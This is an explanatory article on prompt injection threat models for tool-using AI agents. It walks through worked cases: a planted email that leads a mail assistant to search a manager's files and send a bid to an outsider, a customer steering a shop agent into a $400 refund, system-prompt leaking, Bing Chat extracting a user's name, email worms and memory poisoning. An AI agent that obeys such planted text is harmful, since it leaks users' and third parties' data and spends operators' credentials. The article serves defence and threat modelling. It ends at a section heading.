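# Prompt injection and data exfiltration as threat models for AI agents with tools

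## Agents, tools and the parts of a threat model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that responds to text with more text. The attacker gets text into the model's input that leads the model to do something the software's operators or users did not want. The attacker can be a user who types the text into the system (direct prompt injection) or can plant it in something the system will read, such as an email or a web page (indirect prompt injection). One possible result is data exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place where the attacker can read it.

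The possible harm depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that only converses can give a bad answer. An agent can also send an email, delete a file or run a program, because its operator (the person or company that builds or runs it) has connected the model to tools.

An office manager at a small building firm might use a mail assistant with four tools, which let it read her inbox, search her files, fetch web pages and send mail in her name.

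### The agent loop

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by choosing and calling a function) and puts the results into the next prompt. For example, suppose the manager types a request to find out whether the timber supplier has confirmed Thursday's delivery and let the site foreman know.

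The operator's software first assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives at one step. At this point the context contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a description of each of the four tools, and the manager's request. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. This call requests a search of the inbox for mail from the supplier.

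The model has no connection to the mailbox, so ordinary software picks up the tool call, runs the search and adds the text of the supplier's email to the end of the context. Then the model runs again on the longer context. The supplier has written that Thursday is fine unless a road closure goes ahead, and has linked to the council's page about it, so the second output is a call to fetch that page. The third is a call to search the manager's files for the foreman's address, and the fourth is a call to send the mail. The fifth is a plain reply to the manager with no tool call, so the loop stops.

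In symbols, if $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, $o_t$ the model's output and $r_t$ the result of the tool call, then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + o_t + r_t$$

where the plus sign means joining text end to end. Nothing drops out. (Agents on long jobs do cut or summarise old context to save room, but on a job of five steps there is no need.) The supplier's email arrives after the first run of the model and is then part of the input to the other four, including the one that settles who gets the outgoing mail and what is in it. A text that the agent reads for one narrow purpose can bear on everything it does afterwards.

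By the last step, the operator, the manager, the supplier, the council and whoever typed up the firm's address list have all contributed text to the same context. The operator's software can label the different parts, and developers can train models to give the operator's words more weight than a stranger's. But as Vassilev and colleagues point out, data and instructions still reach the model through the same channel. They compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types text into a form and the database runs it as a command.

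Some researchers define an agent as more than a loop with a few tools. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) requires an agent to take in input from its environment, keep state over several turns, make and carry out plans, and change its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The mail assistant more or less qualifies under either definition. Chu also makes the more useful point that harm can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take. The assistant is allowed to search the manager's files and to send mail, so it could find the payroll file and mail it to a stranger without breaking a rule at any step.

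### What goes into a threat model

A threat model states what needs protection, who might attack it, what the attacker can do and know, and what counts as a successful attack. It has six parts.

An asset is anything the owner would mind losing, such as the contents of a mailbox or the ability to send mail under a trusted name. The attacker is the person or group who wants to get at it. Capability is what the attacker can do to the system, knowledge is what they know about it, including its defences, and the goal is the outcome they would count as success. A trust boundary is a point where text or control passes between parties who do not trust each other equally, and where a designer would want a check, such as the point where an outside email enters an agent's context.

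Security claims mean little without a threat model. Nobody could test the claim that "the assistant resists prompt injection", because it leaves open who is attacking and what they want. A more specific claim is that "a stranger who can send the manager one email, and who does not know what defences the assistant has, cannot get it to send them any of her files". A tester could refute this in an afternoon. If it survived, a buyer would know what protection they were getting, and that it might not extend to a stranger who knows the defences or sends fifty emails.

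### NIST's scheme of capabilities and goals

Vassilev and colleagues offer a standard vocabulary for several of these parts in a report that NIST issued as voluntary guidance in March 2025 (AI 100-2 E2025). They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they list four attacker capabilities.

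- *Query access* means that the attacker can submit inputs to the model, as anyone with an account on a public chatbot can. It comes in degrees, since some services also let the caller change the model's settings or see the probabilities behind its output.
- *Resource control* means that the attacker can change documents, web pages or other material that the system will take in while it runs.
- *Training data control* is the power to insert or alter some of the examples from which the model learns.
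- *Model control* is the power to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. An attacker may have it where a developer has published those numbers or lets customers train the model further.

Direct prompt injection uses query access, and indirect prompt injection uses resource control. Attackers mostly use the other two capabilities before the operator starts writing the system prompt, and an operator who rents a model from a large developer can do little about them.

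For the mail assistant, resource control is much easier to obtain than the ability to make requests as the manager. An attacker needs her login to type a request to the assistant, but anyone who knows her address can put text in front of the model by emailing her.

The scheme also has four goals.

- *Availability*: the attacker disrupts other people's timely access to the system or to some function of it. Denial of service belongs here.
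- *Integrity*: the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants.
- *Privacy*: the attacker gets at restricted information, either about the model itself or in the material that the model can read. Traditional computer security more often calls this confidentiality.
- *Misuse*: the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. The usual case is a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model produce output that its developer has restricted.

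Misuse is the newest of the four. For predictive AI, such as a program that sorts images into classes, Vassilev and colleagues use only the other three, which are the traditional three in computer security.

Vassilev and colleagues have no separate category for actions, which is a little awkward for agents. When an attacker hijacks an agent so that it carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's or alongside it, they class the attack under integrity. They treat a mail program that forwards private messages to an attacker as a breach of privacy, though the forwarding is also an action the user didn't request, and they allow that some attacks blend the two. In their account, indirect prompt injection can serve at least three of the four attacker goals: availability, integrity and privacy. A defender who knows only that an attack uses prompt injection therefore doesn't yet know what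 the attacker is after.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the machine-learning system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues also classify adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, as white-box.

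These levels come from work on models, but for an attacker targeting an agent, the useful facts are often which tools it has, what its system prompt contains, and whether a person must approve outgoing mail. A stranger may know none of this about a firm's private system, but can learn a good deal about a commercial product by buying it. An operator would be unwise to assume a black-box attacker just because the model's developer keeps its parameters secret.

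Chu objects more generally that existing taxonomies sort threats by type of attack and leave out which component is weak and how long the attack takes to unfold. Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up through memory and tools to governance, and adds four time spans. When Chu placed 116 papers on this grid, only 6.3% of the placements concerned the slower attacks on the top three layers, where Chu locates the most severe threats. One person classified all the papers, so the exact share deserves little weight, but it stayed below 9% in Chu's robustness checks.

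The complaint partly applies to NIST's scheme. The scheme does record the stage of the system's life, but its "deployment" stage covers everything that can happen to a running agent. The scheme describes attackers well, but a designer deciding where to put a check also needs to know where the trust boundaries are.

On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2025 report, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. It uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the 2025 report uses "AI". It keeps the arrangement by goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the 2025 terms should remain usable.

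### The mail assistant as a case

A threat model for the mail assistant needs a few more details. The operator is a software company that sells the assistant to small firms and wrote all four tools itself. The user is the office manager. The assistant runs with her rights, so it can open every email and file she can, and it sends mail under her name. It calls tools without asking for approval and starts each session with no memory of the last. A careful operator would add controls, but starting with none makes it easier to see what each one achieves.

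Her emails and files are the obvious assets. They also hold other people's private information, such as the foreman's sick notes, customers' addresses and bids that subcontractors would not want each other to see. Her name is an asset too, because the firm's bookkeeper is more likely to act on a payment request from her address than on one from a stranger. She also depends on correct answers. If the assistant wrongly tells her that the timber is coming on Thursday, a crew stands idle. The operator's assets include the system prompt, its reputation and the money it spends on each run of the model.

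The people who can put text in front of the model are a larger group than the people who use it.

| Text in the context | Who can write it | What the writer needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The operator | Control of the product |
| Requests | The manager | Her login (query access) |
| Emails in the inbox | Anyone at all | Her address (resource control) |
| Files | The manager, colleagues, and outsiders whose attachments she has saved | A shared folder, or an attachment she keeps (resource control) |
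| Web pages | The site's owner, and on many sites anyone who can post a comment | A page that the assistant will fetch (resource control) |

The last three rows are untrusted content, meaning anything in the context that someone other than the operator or the user could have written. The files are most likely to surprise the manager, because she thinks of the folder as hers, but half its contents may have arrived as attachments. Content from a familiar sender is also untrusted, because an attacker may have taken over the timber supplier's account.

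The two most important trust boundaries here are the point where outside text enters the context and the point where software turns the model's tool call into a real action. Software enforces no boundary within the context itself. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model receives untrusted input, and build the rest of the system accordingly. On that assumption, the second boundary has to hold even when the first has failed.

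They also use mail programs for two of their examples. In one, an injected prompt leads the model to forward certain emails to the attacker's inbox. In the other, a malicious email leads the model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a worm. If the forwarding attack is applied to the mail assistant, the asset is the manager's correspondence. The attacker is a stranger whose resource control is limited to one email in her inbox. The stranger knows which product she uses but not how the operator has defended it. The goal is a breach of privacy, and the attacker succeeds when a copy of a private message reaches them. The attack crosses both boundaries, entering as an email and leaving as a call to the tool that sends mail.

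Nearly all of this changes with a different attacker. Suppose the manager wants to read the operator's system prompt. Her capability is query access, the asset belongs to the operator, and the prompt can reach her in an ordinary reply, without any tool call. A filter on incoming email would not stop her.

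## Direct prompt injection: the attacker is the user

The manager who tries to read the operator's system prompt is attempting direct prompt injection. People found this form first, in 2022, when a typical application did little more than insert the user's text into a prompt written by the developer, such as "Translate the text below into French."

### Where the term came from

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which the user's text told OpenAI's GPT-3 to print a phrase of the user's choice instead of following the developer's instruction to translate the text. GPT-3 printed the phrase, even when Goodside rewrote the developer's instruction to warn the model about tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases (Willison, 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against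 GPT-3*).

Neither of them found the flaw first. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security firm, had reported it privately to OpenAI on May 3. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on May 19, then published the report on September 22, when Willison's term was already in the news. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events. According to Wikipedia, Cefalu had called the flaw "command injection".

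Outsiders were using the attack within days. On September 15 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, so anyone on Twitter could write part of its prompt. Willison recorded that people got it to repeat its instructions and to promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In the workshop paper *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Perez and Ribeiro named two outcomes of direct prompt injection. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a chosen string instead of doing its task. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print the application's own prompt. Perez and Ribeiro used short handwritten instructions to attack 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. On the most capable GPT-3 model they tried, goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time with a hateful target string and 70%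 with a harmless one. Prompt leaking succeeded 23.6% of the time with the best of three wordings and 2.9% with the worst, so a tester who tried only the worst would have thought the prompts fairly safe.

Goal hijacking succeeded against the least capable of the five models only 13.8% of the time, and the researchers concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. They tested one family of models in 2022, before developers trained models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The applications also had no tools, so an attacker could get only text out of them.

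### Injection and jailbreaking

Vassilev and colleagues define a direct prompting attack as any attack that a system's primary user carries out through query access. This category includes jailbreaks. It also includes direct prompt injection, in which the user's instructions are combined with a prompt that a more trusted party has written, such as the operator's system prompt.

An attack can be a jailbreak without being a prompt injection, or the reverse. Someone who persuades a model with no system prompt to produce restricted output has jailbroken it but has not injected anything. A customer who gets a translation service to write a school essay has overridden the operator's instructions, but the model's developer probably has no rule against school essays.

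In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) draws much the same line, saying that an attack is prompt injection only if trusted text has been joined to untrusted text. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection targets an application built on top of it. The distinction matters when choosing a defence, because a detector trained on jailbreaks may catch a disguised request for a dangerous recipe but miss an instruction to forward the latest sales figures. That instruction looks harmful only to someone who knows what the application is for.

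Willison concedes that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap a lot. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides those rules is also a jailbreak.

Other sources define the terms differently. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection in an earlier edition of *LLM01*. NIST's previous edition classified jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in January 2024. NIST's 2025 edition separates the two in its definitions but not always in its text. Several of the defences it lists against direct prompt injection are defences against jailbreaks. It also names jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection, although its glossary reserves the word for attacks by the user.

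The 2024 survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* classifies attacks by how they are disguised, with a jailbreak making a harmful request look harmless and an injection making the user's text look like an instruction from the system. That fits some attacks, but Goodside's text told the model to do something else without pretending to come from the developer.

Definitions of "prompt injection" vary, so readers have to check whether a published figure for it includes jailbreaks.

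### What a user can gain

The simplest thing an attacker can gain is output that the developer or operator has restricted. In 2024 Willison thought the most common harm from jailbreaking was an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not heard of a real crime that depended on a jailbreak. He was judging much weaker models than today's. Embarrassment can still matter to an operator. The recruitment bot, for example, made its threats under the startup's name.

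A user may also want the system prompt, which some companies regard as a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain model-dataset pairs. Similar queries can expose other hidden context. If an operator gives the model database rows so that it can answer in general terms, a user may be able to extract the rows. An operator can block replies that overlap with the system prompt, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, nobody has shown that this defense is rigorous.

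OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret, because users can work out most of its rules by watching how the application behaves. In one of its examples, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. Knowing the limit does a customer little good if the bank's software enforces it, but if the bank relies on the model to enforce it, the customer now knows which rule to try to get the model to break. A password in the system prompt is worse, because whoever extracts it can use it without going through the chatbot.

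The third thing an attacker can gain is a tool call the operator did not mean to allow. This matters most when an agent serves the public but holds the operator's credentials.

Suppose an online lamp shop puts an agent on its website for customers to chat with. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds through the shop's payment service, using the shop's own key. In the system prompt, the shop tells the agent to refund up to $50 on orders less than 30 days old and to pass anything else to the staff.

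A customer wants a $400 refund for a chandelier. She can't request it from the payment service directly because she has no key. But if her message leads the model to call the refund tool with her order number and the full amount, the payment service will receive a valid request with the shop's key attached and pay it. Nothing in the request shows that the customer wanted the refund and the shop did not. The $50 limit existed only as a sentence in the model's context, alongside the customer's own text.

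The office manager would gain much less by the same means. Her mail assistant runs with her own rights, so at most she can get it to send an email she could have sent herself. The lamp shop's customer can use rights she lacks, and so can anyone else with a web browser. Vassilev and colleagues mention a more technical version, in which a user manipulates an agent's tool calls to run their own commands on the operator's database.

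OWASP recommends leaving such decisions to software outside the model, which should enforce permissions in a predictable and auditable way. In the lamp shop, the refund tool would check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that it is recent enough and that the amount is no more than $50. It would reject any request that failed these checks, even if the customer had persuaded the model to make it. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the rights it needs. The public agent might only look up orders and make small refunds, while a second agent, open only to staff, handles the chandeliers.

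Some decisions are hard to write as code, such as whether a photograph shows a broken lamp. If the shop also refunds lamps that arrive broken, it may want the model to make that judgment. A customer might then send a photograph of someone else's broken lamp, which is ordinary fraud and works on human clerks too, or attempt prompt injection by typing an instruction to approve the claim whatever the photograph shows. The shop loses the same amount either way, and a cap on each customer's refunds would limit the loss.

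### Controls that depend on an account

The customer has to log in before the agent will discuss her order, and she has to return to the same chat for every attempt. This gives the shop some defences that don't depend on the model resisting her. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that operators log what users do, ban those who appear malicious, verify identities and limit the number of queries. The shop will probably have to take these steps itself, because the company that supplies the model may see only the shop's account.

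A limit on attempts is useful because a model's output is partly random. As Perez and Ribeiro point out, an attacker can exploit this by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%. Five attempts then give the customer about a 5% chance of a refund, and a hundred attempts give her about a 63% chance. A real attacker learns from each failure, so the second figure is probably too low. A daily limit on messages keeps $n$ small. The log also records the failed attempts, so the shop may notice them before one succeeds.

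A ban is less effective when it is easy to open a new account. If signing up takes a minute and an email address, the customer can return under another name and start again. An identity check makes this harder. The shop already has a rough one if it sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, since the card has an owner. The recruitment startup had no such control over people on Twitter, who could address its bot without becoming customers.

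These controls have drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that restrictions on use can interfere with good uses. A customer with a complicated but honest complaint, for example, may run out of messages. The logs contain private conversations that the shop now has to protect. A ban may come only after the first $400 is gone. None of these controls works against a third party who plants text in a web page, because that person has no account to suspend.

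### Hard cases

Suppose the building firm has an internal agent that can read the whole payroll because the director uses it. A bricklayer at the firm is allowed to see only his own payslip, and the system prompt instructs the agent not to show him anyone else's pay. If he types something that gets around this instruction, he has carried out a direct prompt injection by NIST's definition, even though he is an employee with a legitimate login.

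But suppose he just asks what the foreman earns, and the agent tells him. He has overridden nothing, so it is hard to call this an attack, yet the same salary has leaked. By OWASP's discussion of system prompts, the firm made the same mistake in both cases when it let the model decide who may see what. Account-based controls are unusually strong here, at least as a deterrent, because the employer knows who typed the question and can discipline him.

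Other users attack only their own agent. If the office manager had written the system prompt herself and ran the assistant on her own computer, she would be both operator and user. There would be no party more trusted than her whose instructions she could override, so her attack would not be prompt injection under NIST's definition. The definition does apply to the commercial assistant, but the software company could lose only things like the wording of its prompt and the cost of running the model. She could still jailbreak the model and use its output to harm someone else, even if the agent was her own.

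Someone once asked Willison, who had been collecting examples of chatbots that could leak data, whether an attacker who had typed the prompt and supplied everything else would already have the data. Willison replied that the attack happens when someone copies in a document, perhaps for a summary, without knowing that it contains malicious instructions.

The definitions are hardest to apply when a user pastes in a document that contains an attacker's instructions. NIST's glossary says that indirect injection works through resource control "rather than through user-provided input", which seems to make this case direct. Its main text says that a third party mounts indirect attacks, which makes the case indirect. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* says that direct injection can be accidental, so the paste could count as direct. Classifying the attack by who wrote the instructions, which makes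 it indirect, is more useful because the defender then treats the user as the victim and looks elsewhere for the attacker.

An attacker can also get a message submitted as the user's without the user pasting anything. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), an advisory from the security firm Tenable, describes a flaw that let an attacker build a link to ChatGPT containing a message. When the user clicked the link, the page loaded and submitted the message as the user's own. Tenable reported the flaw in April 2025, and OpenAI added protections against automatic submission. Training the model to prioritize user messages over documents would not have helped, because the attacker's text arrived as a user message, and the account records would also have attributed it to the victim.

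## Indirect prompt injection: the attacker writes what the agent reads

The lamp shop's customer had to log in and type the attack herself, but a third party can attack an agent without talking to it, by planting text in an email or web page that the agent reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first full account of this attack and named it indirect prompt injection.

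### The 2023 paper

Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that a model's attacker was also the person prompting it. That assumption became unsafe when companies connected models to search engines and mailboxes. A model takes its instructions in plain language, so feeding it text from strangers is close to running strangers' code. An attacker could affect other people's systems remotely, with less technical skill than most attacks on machine learning require.

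The researchers tried this on three kinds of system. The first was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, a finished product that ran on GPT-4 and whose inner workings they could not see. Its sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, so they attacked it with pages stored on their own computers rather than on the public web. The second was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The third was a set of chat applications they built on OpenAI models, with mock tools for searching, fetching pages, handling email, reading an address book and keeping notes.

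Bing Chat followed instructions that the researchers had hidden in a page, and usually kept following them for the rest of the conversation. It also accepted text from a page that would have ended the chat if the user had typed it. In one demonstration, the planted text gave it only a goal, to get the user's real name. Bing Chat made up its own small talk, learned that the user (one of the researchers) was a journalist, and offered a link that contained the name. Other planted texts made it summarise sources falsely or avoid the *New York Times*. One of the applications the researchers had built emailed the planted text to the user's contacts, and NIST's example of a worm comes from this. The attack on Copilot worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

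Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates because they found it hard to measure success in a conversation that changes with every reply. Their paper shows that the attacks were possible in early 2023, but not how often they would have worked. The successes probably weren't luck, since many of the attack texts worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, the products closest to today's agents.

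They also sorted the attacks by how the text reaches the model. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves the text where an application is likely to find it, such as on a web page or in a code package. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, typically by email. In user-driven delivery, the attacker gets the user to enter it, for instance by hiding it in something the user copies from a website. The ChatGPT link that Tenable reported would also count as user-driven delivery.

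Their last class, hidden injection, covers ways to hide the text from people and filters. An attacker might put it in an image, encode it, or plant a short instruction to fetch a longer one. Hidden text still has to arrive in a page, in a message or through the user, so this is not really a separate route.

### Entry points up to 2026

Agents now read many more kinds of text than Bing Chat did. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch of authority that these entry points share. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page says, and a company can decide what data its tool returns, but neither has the right to decide what someone else's agent does. An injection succeeds when the agent treats authority over content as authority over its actions.

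**Web pages** are the most open entry point. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion archived web addresses for known injection phrases. After separating real instructions from articles and tutorials about prompt injection, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injected instructions, on about eight pages in every million. The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of these, contributors such as people posting job adverts 17.6%, and commenters 1.8%. Many operators were not trying to hijack anyone. Results from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400 instructions, of which roughly 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. The count is a minimum because a search for known phrases misses new wording, and careful attackers are the most likely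 to be missed.

**Email** lets an attacker choose the victim and requires only an address. **Documents** are slower, because an attachment may sit in a folder for months before the agent finds it while searching for something else. **Code repositories** contain text that a programming agent routinely reads, including comments, bug reports and the README, a file that explains how to install and use the software.

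**Tool descriptions** are easier to overlook. The model reads them before calling any tool, so a malicious description can affect an agent that never uses the tool. The mail assistant is safe from this because its operator wrote all four descriptions. Many other agents get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Chu describes how a malicious MCP server that looks like any other to the agent could hide instructions in its descriptions and get the agent to leak data. Wang and colleagues cite the ToolHijacker attack, in which a planted tool document leads the agent to choose the attacker's tool over a rival.

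**Tool results** are the broadest class. Emails and web pages usually reach the model as tool results, but so do bank transactions, hotel reviews and log entries, and an attacker may be able to write a line in any of them. Much of the research considers only this class. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), for example, presents a defence that works inside the model, and assumes that the attacker controls text in tool results but not tool descriptions. A good score in such a test does not measure protection against a dishonest tool supplier.

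**Stored memory** is an entry point for agents that keep notes between sessions, and an injection saved there can keep working long after the original text is gone. An attacker doesn't always need write access to the memory. Chu reports that one attack, MINJA, got malicious records into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time by sending the agent ordinary queries. In that attack, the attacker is a user, as in direct injection, but the victim is whoever uses the agent later.

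**Messages from other agents** can spread an attack when several agents share a job. An attacker who takes over one agent can use its messages to reach others that trust it, even if those agents have had no contact with outside text themselves.

### From an email to a changed plan

Suppose the office manager asks her mail assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One of the eleven new messages comes from an outsider posing as a homeowner who wants a quote for a loft conversion. Most of the message is an ordinary enquiry, but one paragraph is meant for the assistant.

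The model calls the tool to read the new mail, and the operator's software adds all eleven messages to the context, including the outsider's paragraph. The model should now need to run only once more, to write the summary.

Whether the attack works depends on the model's second run. If the model treats the paragraph as part of the email, it writes the summary, perhaps with a warning, and the loop stops. If it treats the paragraph as a request, it outputs a tool call the manager never asked for, such as a search of her files for recent bids. The software can't distinguish this from a search she wanted, so it runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model's third output is a call that emails a bid to an outside address. The fourth is the summary. The manager reads that a homeowner would like a quote and notices nothing wrong.

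For the outsider's attack to work, the email had to get past the spam filter, the manager had to ask for something that made the assistant open it, the model had to comply, and the mail tool had to send without her approval. A defender can try to stop the attack at any of these points.

Russinovich calls this kind of attack tool hijack, because the model makes a call of the attacker's choosing. In parameter manipulation, the model makes the call the user wanted but with an argument the attacker chose. For example, if the assistant has a payment tool and the manager asks it to pay a supplier's invoice, planted text might change the account number, and the sequence of calls would still look correct.

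### How the two forms differ

| | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | A third party |
| Access needed | An account or an open chat window | Somewhere to put text that the agent will read |
| Who is harmed | Mostly the operator | Mostly the user, and people whose data she holds |
| Can the victim notice? | Often, from the operator's logs | Often not, because the reply can look normal |
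| Can the operator ban the attacker? | Yes, if new accounts are hard to get | Rarely, because the attacker needs no account |
| Does one text reach many victims? | Someone has to enter it each time | Yes, every agent that reads it |
| What the attacker knows | Sees the replies and can adjust | Often neither the user's request nor the defences |

The first two rows follow from the definitions, but the attacker's access can be more legitimate than the table suggests. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the attacker is a company that writes the text about its own product, as it is supposed to, so it doesn't need to break into anything or get extra permission.

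The harm usually falls on the user because the agent works with her rights and data. NIST's 2025 report makes the same point about the primary user. The user also triggers the attack by asking for something that leads the agent to the planted text. *AgentSys* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why indirect injection can do more damage than direct injection. The other two are the power of agents' tools and the ease of planting text in many places. The argument about tools is the weakest of the three because agents facing direct injection can have powerful tools too, as the lamp shop's agent did when a customer attacked it.

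The attack is hard to notice because both the injected text and its effects can be hidden. About 70% of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, so a manager who opened such a page to check it would see nothing odd. The operator may have a complete log, but it shows the manager's own assistant sending mail under her name, whereas with direct injection the log shows the attacker's messages under the attacker's account.

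That account also makes a ban possible. An operator can block an email address or a website, but a stranger can get another in minutes. The measures NIST lists against indirect injection therefore mostly deal with the text, for example by training models to trust some sources less or by filtering out instructions. A site owner or mail provider may be able to close the attacker's account with them if anyone traces the text to it.

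The difference in scale is easiest to see with numbers. If $N$ agents read a planted text and each one follows it with probability $p$, the expected number of victims is

$$Np$$

An injection that works once in a thousand tries is of little use against a single lamp shop, which would notice hundreds of failed messages from the same customer. If the same text is planted on a page that 10,000 agents read, it works on ten of them on average, and each failure happens on a different person's system. Agents built on the same model tend to respond to the same text in the same way, so the actual number may be zero or far more than ten. People who plant text already reuse it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions they collected, and one template appeared on more than 1,000 hosts.

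An attacker who plants text and waits has this reach but knows little about the agents that will read it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of defences, assumes the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or which defence the agent has, so one text has to work across many different requests. The attacker also gets poor feedback. For example, an attacker who diverts payments can count the ones that arrive but not the attempts that failed. However, an attacker who buys a copy of the same product can practise on it first.

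An agent can also supply information that the attacker lacks. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a personal assistant and had six models play its users. A provider who knew nothing about any user could add fixed text to the material about one product. The assistant then looked up each user's needs and wrote the personalized sales pitch itself. The simulated users were more likely to approve the product with the planted text than with neutral text in all 18 combinations of setting and user model. Average gains in the three settings ranged from 34 to 77 percentage points. Real people may be harder to persuade than models playing them, but the pitch could be accurate and relevant, so a user would have little reason to suspect it.

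### When the data should contain instructions

In the examples so far, the planted text had no authority to instruct the agent, but some of what an agent reads does. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, tells agents to treat the content of emails, documents and comments as data and to follow only the task they were given. That rule works well when the assistant is summarizing the morning's mail. But if the manager asks it to do everything on her to-do list, an agent that followed the rule literally would read the list without doing any of the tasks on it.

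Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that most instructions in third-party text are harmless and many are necessary, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. They wrote 60 tasks that an agent could finish only by following at least one such instruction. GPT-4o completed 53% of them with no defence and no attack. It completed 10% with PIGuard, a filter that screens tool results for injections, and none with a similar filter from ProtectAI. *AlignSentinel* (2026) addresses such false alarms by generating harmless tool results that look like injections, as examples for a detector.

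A filter or a model also can't identify injections by looking for text that changes what the agent does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that retrieved text is supposed to do that, or there would be no point in retrieving it. For example, the supplier's email about a road closure legitimately changed the assistant's plan by sending it to the council's website.

Researchers have tried other ways to distinguish injections from legitimate content. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines an injection by its form, as text that is not ordinary content for its type of source and that gives instructions to the agent. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) goes by source. If the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email do not count as injection. The agent instructions in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) go by scope. They give more weight to content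 the agent was sent to fetch than to content it came across on the way, and they forbid any action requested only by a tool result.

All three tests handle the fake homeowner correctly, but the to-do list is harder. The test of form lets everything through because instructions are ordinary content for a to-do list. The test of source also lets everything through because the manager named the list. That would be a mistake if a colleague or an intruder could edit the list. The test of scope, applied strictly, blocks the whole job because every action on the list comes from a tool result.

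Russinovich treats such cases as a separate problem, delegated authority. When a user tells the agent to follow a document, obeying it is arguably correct, and the failure is in not checking who wrote it. *CounterSteer* does not try to prevent this. The problem matters in practice because attacks succeed most often on these requests. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had left open. With a standard attack and no defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's task 87.5% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to the document, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the ranking of the three kinds of request is more informative than the exact rates.

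It seems best to start with who can edit the list. If only the manager can, the assistant may as well treat an entry as a request from her, but if half the firm can, each entry is a request from a colleague. In either case, it would help to limit what the list can authorise. An entry might be enough to order a skip but not to send out the payroll.

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports that agents with wide privileges treat a project's documentation, such as its README, as trusted guidance and follow its links without asking. The attacks worked about equally well wherever the instruction appeared in the file. An agent installing software has to follow the README, and a malicious step looks like any other step. But anyone who installs a program already trusts its author, who could have put the attack in the code. Greshake and colleagues noted that importing a code package already lets its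 author run code on the user's machine. A poisoned README adds more danger when the agent only reads the project, or when somebody other than the author can edit the file.

### Colleagues and accidents

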